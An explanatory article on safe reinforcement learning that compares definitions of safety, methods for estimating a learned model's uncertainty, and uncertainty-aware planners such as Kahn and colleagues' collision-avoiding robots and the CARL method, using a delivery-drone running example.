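# Safe reinforcement learning without explicit constraints: uncertainty-aware planning compared with constrained methods and shielding

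## What safety means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the designers attach to what happens. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance and healthcare among its uses. A bad trial is harmless in a game but can do real damage when it involves a robot or a patient. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with this risk.

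*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it also matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition does not specify how strict the constraints are, whether safety matters during learning, or how designers should achieve it. They can set a limit that the agent must respect, or they can make the agent cautious where it knows little and rely on that caution to keep it safe.

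### The decision problem

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM* (November 2025), uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone moves north, east, south or west on a grid in which some cells contain buildings. It has to deliver a parcel to a particular cell, but the wind sometimes pushes it off course.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each transition. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also includes in its definition a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that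 the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … that a policy collects. Because the wind makes the return vary from flight to flight, the usual aim is to maximise its expected value.

Suppose a drone earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 2 for every move, with no discount (γ = 1). One route takes four moves, two of them through a gap between buildings where each move carries a 5% chance that the wind blows the drone into a wall. The other is a twelve-move detour in the open, which returns 100 − 24 = 76. The drone gets through the gap with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so if a crash ends the flight with no further penalty, the expected return of that route is about 82.5. An agent that maximises expected return therefore flies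 through the gap and crashes on nearly one delivery in ten, because the designers left crashes out of the reward. If the reward subtracts 100 points per crash, the gap route's expected return drops to about 72.8 and the same agent takes the detour.

That calculation requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually doesn't know at the start. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. García and Fernández warn that this may mean constant crashes for a robot helicopter learning to hover.

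Some agents learn the value of each action directly from experience. Others first learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then plan by using it to simulate sequences of actions. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that models are useful for safety because an agent with one can foresee a collision, whereas an agent without one typically has to experience some collisions before it learns to avoid them. But a learned model is wrong in places, and its errors compound over a long plan because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

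### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. García and Fernández make much the same distinction between "parameter" and "inherent" uncertainty. The gust in the gap is aleatoric. After ten thousand flights, the agent may have estimated the 5% probability of hitting the wall quite precisely, but it will still hit the wall 5% of the time. The drone's uncertainty about the wind over a park where it has never flown is epistemic, and a few dozen flights would mostly remove it.

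Danger is different from both kinds of uncertainty. Flying through the gap is dangerous even though the agent understands it well. The agent knows little about a first flight over the park, but if the park is empty grass, there is nothing to hit. An agent that only avoided the unfamiliar would refuse to fly over the park and keep flying through the gap. The variance of the return is also an unreliable guide to danger. García and Fernández note that a policy with small variance can carry a large risk. For example, a drone that hit the same wall at the same point on every flight would have no variance in its return.

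*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines certainty and safety as separate conditions. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task. A state and action belong to the "certain safe set" only if the prediction's uncertainty is below a threshold and the state is not a failure. Without the threshold, the agent would plan on predictions that have no data behind them. The second condition is also needed because the agent could otherwise head for a failure that the model predicts well.

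### Three meanings of "safe"

Two papers can both promise safety and promise quite different things. Let cost mean a signal, separate from reward, that counts harm or rule-breaking. Most definitions are then a version of one of these:

- Expected cost stays below a bound: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.
- Failure has at most a stated probability: P(some state up to step T is unsafe) ≤ δ.
- Failure never happens: with probability 1, the agent stays within the limit at every step.

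Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations of safety and observe that those requiring safety with probability 1 usually lower the reward an agent can earn.

One definition of safety is a bound on expected cost, which limits only the average across runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and states that it does not guarantee a low cost on every run. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much the cost can vary between runs. The agent can go left repeatedly, gaining one unit of reward and taking one unit of damage each time, until it goes right and stops. Under a strict limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode. If only the expected damage has to stay at 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average the same damage, but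 because each step under the second is an independent draw, one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in seven ends with more than ten units.

For the drone in the gap, the first two definitions agree. A crash ends the flight, so if it has a cost of 1, the expected cost and the crash probability are both 0.0975, which meets a bound of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. The definitions differ when cost can accumulate during a flight. Suppose each cell over a schoolyard has a cost of 1, and a policy enters the schoolyard on one flight in a hundred, crossing twenty cells each time. Its probability of failure is 1%, and its expected cost is 0.2.

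The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a bound of δ on the expected number also bounds the probability at δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this bound as a cost constraint. Over T + 1 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe step costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. With N unsafe steps the total is N − δ, so the constraint keeps the expected value of N at or below δ. (With a discount factor γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1−γ).) However, a limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on the expected number. The schoolyard policy easily meets a 5% limit on the probability of failure but breaks the corresponding limit on expected cost, so designers who use the expected-cost limit in place of the probability limit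 rule out some policies they would have accepted.

The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees "with high probability" that every selected policy meets the expected-cost bound. That probability, at least 1 − 2δ, is over the randomness of learning. Because the bound applies to average cost, the theorem does not directly limit the chance that any one flight goes wrong.

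A stated probability of failure also means little without a time span. A crash risk of one in a thousand per flight becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash over a thousand flights. For this reason, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines its probabilistic guarantees over a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. To guarantee that failure never happens, the review treats the environment as an opponent that may choose the worst outcome at every step. It notes that this can be overly conservative and is sometimes unattainable, since no drone can rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. Even this guarantee depends on an accurate model, because nothing stops the drone from entering a state that the model wrongly lists as harmless.

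Roboticists use a similar scale. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks constraints from strongest to weakest as hard, probabilistic and soft. At the lowest level, the system only encourages constraint satisfaction, which does not necessarily bound expected cost or anything else.

### During training or only afterwards

Any of these promises can apply to the finished policy, to the learning period, or to both. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms with a limit on cumulative cost usually aim for safety after convergence and only encourage it before then. Algorithms that try to guarantee safety during training typically impose a limit at every step. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data does not act in the real environment while it learns, so all the risk comes at deployment.

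Two methods can learn equally good policies but fail very different numbers of times during training. On a simulated walking robot, Eisele and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, an established algorithm that limits failures in expectation. The two achieved similar returns, but their agent had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training. This count excludes any failures that occurred while collecting each method's initial batch of data. They also say that earlier methods with safety during training tend to rely on strong assumptions, such as known dynamics or a safe initial controller.

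García and Fernández argue that an agent without outside knowledge cannot completely avoid undesirable states in a high-risk environment, because an agent exploring at random has to visit such a state before it can label it undesirable. A few such visits do little harm where mistakes are easy to undo.

### States with no way back

A safety violation can become inevitable before it happens. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even with full braking. They define an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself a safety violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. For the drone, an example might be having too little battery charge to reach any landing place. The state would then have to include the charge as well as the cell.

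A list of forbidden states is therefore not enough to keep an agent safe. The agent must also avoid the irrecoverable states around them, and the engineer cannot simply add these to the list, because identifying them requires knowledge of the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn. Thomas and colleagues address this by assuming that a violation follows from any irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. An agent with an accurate enough model then only has to look that far ahead. For the car, this is the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

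The vocabulary varies between papers. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), a state is viable if some policy keeps the agent safe from there forever, and irrecoverable if it is safe now but not viable. Eisele and colleagues include failure states among the "unviable" ones, and because their environments are noisy, for viability they require only a high probability of staying safe over a finite horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses "dangerous" for any state from which a hostile environment could force a failure, a weaker condition that more states meet. For example, a cell beside a wall is dangerous if the worst possible gust would make a drone crash whatever move it made, even if the drone would usually stay safe there.

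Conventional algorithms often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This property, called ergodicity, does not hold for a drone that cannot fly again after a crash. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption and instead required the agent to preserve a way back to its initial state.

### Where the limit is stated

An explicit constraint is a limit that designers set on cost, states or actions, which the policy must satisfy regardless of reward. A constrained Markov decision process bounds expected cumulative cost, and a shield blocks actions that are unsafe according to a model. Implicit safety involves no separate limit and results from how the objective treats uncertainty. For instance, the agent may penalise each route in proportion to its uncertainty about that route, or judge each plan by the worst outcome consistent with the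 data. Designers could explicitly require a drone to crash on at most one flight in a hundred. A drone that crashes that rarely without this requirement, because it discounts unfamiliar routes, is implicitly safe.

"Implicit safety" describes how certain methods work and is not the name of an established school. The term is easily confused with "implicit constraint," which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez use for a limit that does exist but has no closed formula, so the system has to learn a function that checks it.

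Designers who take the implicit approach must also define what is bad. Thomas and colleagues need the engineer to specify the unsafe states, which their method then penalises through the reward. Eisele and colleagues require very little domain knowledge, but they still need a definition of failure and some initial data. An agent that only avoids uncertainty, without any such signal, has the same problem as the drone that avoids the park and flies through the gap.

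Existing classifications divide the field differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has three categories: shaping the reward so that the agent prefers safe actions, constraining the agent through a second cost function, and shielding, which blocks unsafe actions when the agent tries to take them. A penalty for uncertainty fits fairly well under reward shaping, but asking a human for help doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

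García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first changes the objective by planning for the worst case, weighing risk against return or adding constraints. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using demonstrations, advice from a teacher or a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the groups overlap, since changing the objective also changes what the agent explores. An agent that asks for help belongs to the second group, while the first contains both implicit methods, such as worst-case planning, and methods with explicit constraints.

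## How a learned model measures its own uncertainty

To be cautious where data are scarce, an agent needs an uncertainty estimate that rises as the data thin out. An ordinary neural network gives a prediction without indicating whether the drone has crossed that place ten thousand times or never visited it. Most methods get the estimate from an ensemble, dropout or a Gaussian process.

### Ensembles

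Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most common approach, the bootstrap ensemble. It works like this:

1. From N recorded transitions, draw N at random with replacement. Some transitions come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Train a network on that sample, starting from random weights.
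3. Repeat with fresh samples and fresh weights until there are, say, five networks.
4. Give all five the same state and action. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread of their outputs is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Where data are plentiful, every sample contains much the same evidence, so the networks make nearly the same predictions. Where there are no data, each network's output depends on its random starting weights, so the outputs usually differ. The method relies on this difference, but nothing guarantees it. The same procedure works for any learned quantity, including the reward.

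Each network typically outputs a standard deviation of its own alongside its prediction. Suppose five networks predict how far the wind will push the drone sideways in one move, in metres:

| Place | Five predictions | Average | Spread | Each network's own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between buildings | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| Park | −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

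The spread is the standard deviation of the five predictions. For the park, the squared distances from the mean of 0.50 add up to 1.18, their average is 0.236, and the square root of that is 0.49. The total variance is the variance of the predictions plus the average of the networks' own variances. It is 0.160 in the gap and 0.246 over the park, which gives standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.50. The two places look similar by these totals, but separating the two parts shows that the gap is gusty and well explored, while the park is unexplored. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in this way.

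Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) considers this infeasible for large generative models of the environment, so it trains an ensemble of small predictors alongside a single large model.

### Why a network's own variance is not enough

Training one network and using the standard deviation σ that it outputs would take less computation. Training usually minimises log σ + (y − μ)²/2σ², where μ is the prediction and y is the actual outcome. The best σ² for a given kind of input is the average squared error on training examples of that kind. If μ fits well, the remaining error is mostly noise, so σ measures noise. There are no training examples over the park, so training doesn't correct a wrong σ there, and the network may output a small one.

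Deterministic environments are an exception. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all error there is epistemic, so σ has no noise to learn and can reflect the model's own error. But it learns to do this only for inputs like those in the training data.

A model's predicted uncertainty also depends on the exact formula that training minimises. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined RWM-U, a published system that learns to simulate a four-legged robot. Its code computes the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. On average that equals (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the observed value. This is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the robot is. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step prediction error. RWM-U's developers had read the low value as a sign that the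 environment had little randomness. Their policy uses only the ensemble's spread, so the faulty σ did not affect its behaviour.

### Dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. The engineer trains only one network, runs the same input through it many times with different units switched off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

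The method assumes that these thinned networks are a fair sample of the networks the data would allow, but they are all variations on one trained network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that common approximations of this family stay close to a single solution, so they miss the uncertainty that arises when quite different solutions fit the data equally well. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty for similar reasons, and that its estimates depend on the dropout rate.

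### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with the data. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. After one noise-free measurement, the standard deviation at distance d from the measured point is √(1 − k²) times its earlier value. This factor is 0 at the measured point, 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two, where the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty.

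The confidence bounds are μ(x) ± βσ(x). At a single point, β = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. Safety proofs usually need the bounds to hold everywhere at once, which requires a larger β and an assumption that the true function is about as smooth as the kernel implies. If the wind changes abruptly at the corner of a building, a kernel that assumes gradual change can give bounds that are too narrow there. The time needed for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, and Benechehab and colleagues prefer neural networks for environments with many state variables.

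Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with a Gaussian process on a simple curve, leaving the middle of the input range out of the training data. The Gaussian process's 95% interval widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's stayed roughly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, dropout's errors were large in the region without data, but its variance was no higher there. The intervals did widen when the researchers pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts, but training several networks loses dropout's saving in computation. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, had earlier combined dropout with bootstrapping in robots that learn to avoid obstacles.

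### Right order, wrong size

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly from most to least reliable and still be far too small. A model is calibrated if its uncertainty estimates match the size of its actual errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, a calibrated model's errors fall within one predicted standard deviation about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

Singh tested both properties on RWM-U's ensemble of five, using ten 20-second recordings of one robot. For predictions up to 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation. To reach 68%, the spread had to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100 steps. If the spread is subtracted from the reward, a larger penalty weight can make up for a constant shortfall, but no single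 weight corrects one that grows with the length of the plan.

Part of the problem is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters, so an error in the shared part shifts all five predictions together without increasing their spread. The code also averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back to every network, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

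Using separate networks improved coverage only somewhat. When each member continued from its own predictions, three independent networks that Singh trained reached 48% coverage, compared with 42% for five that shared a trunk. Independent networks can still all make the same mistake because they have the same design and learn from the same recordings. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of these errors on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

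Benechehab and colleagues found the opposite error: their ensemble overstated its uncertainty. They compared ensembles with single autoregressive networks on four sets of recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An autoregressive network predicts the next state one variable at a time, using each predicted variable as an input for the next. On data from a half-trained agent, the ensemble scored 0.233 on a measure of one-step miscalibration (0 is perfect) and the autoregressive network scored 0.056. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Singh measured the spread alone, whereas Benechehab and colleagues added each member's own variance to it. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that the members' variances were already about right, so adding the spread made the total too large.

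Agents trained with the autoregressive network also did better on that dataset, scoring 67 against 14 on a scale where 100 is a fully trained agent. On data from random behaviour, the scores were about equal, at 31 and 32, although the autoregressive network explained only 50% of the variation in the outcome ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble. The researchers suggest that one-step errors matter most for the learning algorithm they used. These results come from one environment and three training runs per method, and they note that a couple of lucky runs can change such comparisons.

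### Dropout against ensembles

Flögel and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles on a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. Their networks are policies, so the uncertainty concerns which action to take and not what will happen next. They trained the robot to swap places with one person, then added sensor noise, noise in the robot's movements, faster people or more people. For each method they used 20 samples or 20 networks. When uncertainty passed a threshold and a person was close, the robot switched to a cautious collision-avoidance rule. The share of collisions that this prevented was:

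| Disturbance | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 79% |
| Noise in movements | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better in every case, despite the evidence that it understates uncertainty. However, the researchers trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and raised it to 0.5 for prediction, and they say that choosing this rate well is crucial. They also set the alarm thresholds by hand after seeing how each method responded to the disturbances. Their test measures whether the estimate rises when something is wrong, and a method can pass it without being calibrated. They conclude that dropout separates the two kinds of uncertainty better, but its epistemic estimate for the robot's heading rose as steeply with sensor noise as with extra people. They acknowledge that all the disturbed scenes were partly unfamiliar to the robot,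 which makes a clean separation difficult.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, and ensembles did better in most of them, including on inputs unlike the training data. But *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms, and there a ten-member ensemble understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, measured by coverage. Dropout with rates learned during training reached full coverage with a tenth as much training, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. Neither method is reliably better, so an engineer has to check the uncertainty estimate on the task at hand.

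### Away from the training data

Any such check is only as reliable as the data it uses, and a planning agent tends to move outside what those data cover. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy searches for actions with high predicted return, so it can exploit errors that make the model overestimate the return. The uncertainty estimate therefore matters most where there are few data to support it.

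*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well an ensemble's disagreement ranks its prediction errors in those places. Latent world models are learned simulators of an environment that make predictions in a compressed representation of the agent's observations. When the task policy chose the actions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. Under random actions it was 0.027, which is practically no relationship.

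Disagreement between ensemble members can even shrink as a prediction becomes less accurate. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the latent model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, five times each, with a separate five-member ensemble to measure uncertainty. Trajectories simulated from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar regions, whether or not the real system would have gone there. The ensemble members agree in familiar regions, so the measured uncertainty fell while the prediction stayed wrong. If the familiar region also had high reward, the model overestimated the return. When an ensemble worked directly on the positions and speeds of a simulated robot, its predictions instead became visibly unstable. The researchers describe their plots of the drift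 towards familiar regions as observations, not definitive findings.

### Correcting the size with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set the width of an interval. Suppose engineers set aside 99 recorded moves that were not used in training, compute the model's error on each, and find that the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres. If the next move comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres. This holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for any distribution of errors. To make the interval wider where an ensemble disagrees, the engineers can divide each error by the ensemble's spread for that move before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 6, the interval extends six times the spread on either side of the prediction.

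The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and future data is equally likely. Successive moves in one flight resemble each other, so the engineers would need to treat each whole flight as one data point. Singh applied a correction of this kind to RWM-U, with a separate multiplier for each prediction length, fitting it on nine recordings and testing it on the tenth. The correction brought coverage within one standard deviation back to within ten percentage points of 68%. Coverage within two standard deviations was only 84% at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. On models that Singh trained, the correction gave an average coverage of 67% over unseen recordings, but only 72 of 180 individual checks were in the acceptable range.

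Reinforcement learning makes this assumption even less likely to hold because the agent's policy changes as it learns. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect with a world model and 192 recorded transitions of a robot arm. They calibrated on a sample weighted towards small arm movements and tested on one weighted towards large movements, where the model's errors were bigger. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 55.0% under the strongest shift, although neither the model nor the physics had changed.

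Their remedy weights each calibration example by how much more often its state and action occur under the new policy than under the old one. A classifier trained to tell old data from new can estimate these weights, and using them restored coverage to 90.9%. The test was favourable because the researchers created the shift through a single known quantity and gave the classifier that same quantity. Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration examples, from 500 to about 73 under the strongest shift. It cannot correct for actions that the old policy never took, so a shield that relies on conformal bounds has the same limitation.

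Even a valid 90% coverage rate is an average over all situations. If one move in twenty is beside a wall, the intervals could contain the true outcome for nearly 95% of the other moves and for none of those beside walls, and still reach 90% overall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases.

Calibration also does not help if prediction errors have little to do with harm. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. Over 200 episodes, a planner without an uncertainty penalty crashed in 26%, and one with a strong penalty on ensemble disagreement crashed in 34%. The increase of sixteen crashes could partly be chance, but the penalty did not make the robot safer. The correlation between disagreement and danger was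 only about 0.1. The penalty steered the robot towards places where its model predicted well, and in narrow corridors these were often close to obstacles. When Wang replaced disagreement with a small network trained on past collisions, the crash rate fell to 14%, and a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and harm begins at a sharp boundary, and says that uncertainty penalties work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics.

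## Planning that slows down when the model is unsure

A planner can tie uncertainty to harm by having its model predict the harm itself. Kahn and colleagues did this in 2017 with a quadrotor and a model car that had to get past obstacles using a single camera. They assumed that the robot's movements were roughly predictable and trained a network to predict collisions, so the spread of the network's predictions measures uncertainty about crashing.

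A network needs examples of collisions to learn to predict them, and a fast collision can wreck the robot. Kahn and colleagues accepted that their robots would crash while learning, and designed the planner so that most crashes would be slow.

### How uncertainty becomes a lower speed

The network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of velocity commands, and outputs a score, which can be any number. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns the score into a probability of collision: a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of −6 becomes 0.25%. By running several networks with dropout switched on, the planner gets a mean score and a standard deviation, and combines them into a cautious estimate:

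P = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

The engineer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty.

The estimated risk depends on whether the planner accounts for disagreement before or after converting scores to probabilities. Suppose five networks give scores of −10, −8, −6, −4 and −2. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 2.83. With λ = 2, the cautious score is about −0.34, which the logistic function converts to a 42% probability of collision. If the planner converted each score to a probability first and then added two standard deviations to the mean, the result would be only 12%. The logistic function maps all large negative scores to values near zero, which hides most of the disagreement when the networks, on average, predict a very low risk of collision. An unfamiliar scene can easily produce both a low average prediction and wide disagreement.

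The planner then minimises

task cost + P × c × speed²

where the task cost measures how far the robot is from its target velocity and c sets how much a collision matters. Suppose the target is 1.6 metres per second, the task cost is the squared shortfall from it, c is 4, and P is the same at every speed. The cheapest speed is then 1.6/(1 + 4P). Using the mean score alone, P is 0.25% and the robot flies at 1.58 metres per second. With the cautious estimate of 42%, it flies at 0.60. Nobody has set a speed limit, but flying fast now costs more than it gains. Even if P were 100%, the robot would creep forward at 0.32 metres per second. If it then hits something, the crash is slow and the network gains an example. As examples accumulate, the networks agree more and the robot speeds up.

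The real planner chooses from a fixed set of plans rather than solving an equation for the speed. The set contains 190 straight lines at various angles and speeds for the quadrotor, and 49 curves for the car. The planner scores each plan, carries out the first command of the best-scoring one, and plans again. After each round of trials, the researchers retrain the networks on all the data so far.

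### Was it the uncertainty, or only the caution?

Kahn and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. They used 50 bootstrapped networks and ran each experiment for 20 rounds of 20 flights, repeating it with five random seeds. With λ = 0, the quadrotor came close to the target speed by the end but had high-speed crashes during training. With λ above zero, the crashes were slower and fewer. Larger values also slowed learning, and at the largest ones the quadrotor never reached the best performance.

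Anything that raises P makes the robot slower, and a slower robot crashes at lower speed, so this result alone doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate was useful. The researchers therefore replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the quadrotor worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor did very badly at the task. This is expected because adding 100 to almost any score gives a collision probability of nearly 1, so the robot moves very slowly everywhere. The uncertainty term did better because it was large in some places and small in others. This control is the best evidence in the paper, although it comes from one simulated obstacle.

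When λ was zero, increasing c, the cost of a collision, didn't reduce crashes either, probably because c multiplies the predicted probability of a collision. If the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar scene a probability near zero, even a large c adds little to the cost.

The researchers trained the real quadrotor for five rounds, with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second. Training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. They used only five networks so that the computation could run in real time. During training the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, λ = 2 gave substantially fewer collisions than λ = 0, especially at high speed. But the quadrotor took longer to approach its target speed, and its final performance fell short.

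The car was allowed to crash at full speed. It started without demonstrations and drove for about 15 minutes per experiment, with a target speed of 1.2 metres per second. With λ = 1 it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0, at a comparable speed. Under both settings, the trained car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision. Kahn and colleagues ran each setting only twice, so the 13% difference is weak evidence.

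The researchers say that the method depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at full speed. If they are too high, it stays slow permanently. The real quadrotor may have stayed slow for this reason, or because the planner does not seek out better strategies and can settle into a poor one. The researchers prove no bound on the number or speed of crashes. They say that reachability methods, which compute the states a system could get into, offer guarantees but cannot handle camera images.

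The method also relies on slow collisions being harmless, which is reasonable for a small car with a bumper. Slowing down helps much less when the danger is that the robot will roll off a ledge.

### Learning the danger in a simulator first

Kahn's robots had to learn what was dangerous while exposed to the danger. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, moved most of that learning into simulators, where crashes do no damage. They compare their agent to an experienced driver in a rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds.

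The CARL method has two phases. In pretraining, the simulator changes a hidden property of the task, such as the car's width, at the start of each episode. An ensemble learns to predict what happens next, and because it isn't given the width, its predictions have to cover cars of many widths. In the adaptation phase, the agent drives a new car, often wider than any it has driven, and a collision now ends the episode. The agent plans cautiously and keeps training the ensemble on what it observes.

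CARL builds on PETS, a 2018 planner that simulates many possible outcomes of each plan and picks the plan with the highest average reward. Zhang and colleagues tried two cautious replacements for that average.

One kind of cautious planner scores each plan by the average of the worse half of its simulated outcomes. Suppose plan A earns 70 in all ten simulations, while plan B earns 90 in nine and loses 20 in the tenth. B has the higher overall average, 79 against 70. But the worse half of B's outcomes averages 68, so the cautious planner picks A. This method needs no definition of danger beyond the reward.

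The other version needs pretraining data in which catastrophic states are labeled. Each network in the ensemble also predicts the probability of catastrophe at each step of a plan, and any prediction above a threshold β, normally 0.5, counts as a warning. The planner subtracts 10,000 points from a plan's score for every warning. In the driving task, reaching the goal earns a bonus of 100, so a single warning outweighs it. In effect, the planner looks for the plan with the fewest warnings and uses reward to break ties.

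A penalty that large behaves much like an explicit constraint. Zhang and colleagues show that their objective can be derived by taking a limit on the summed probability of catastrophe and replacing it with a penalty on that sum, with a fixed weight. However, the method does not enforce a chosen limit, and the probabilities come from a learned model that may be wrong.

They tested both versions on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds:

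| Task | Range in pretraining | Most extreme test |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Turning a corner in a car | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled |

The version with catastrophe labels did best far from the pretraining range. With the widest car, it was the only method that made the turn; the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. In the running task it scored about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same kind of model-based agent without caution. In the ball task it dropped the balls less often than that agent at every size. On poles and cars within the pretraining range, caution made it slightly worse. With very long poles almost every method failed in every episode, but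 CARL failed later.

The version that used only reward was much less reliable. It scored 750 in the running task, well below the agent without caution, and dropped the balls more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aversion to low reward was not enough to keep the running robot's head off the ground.

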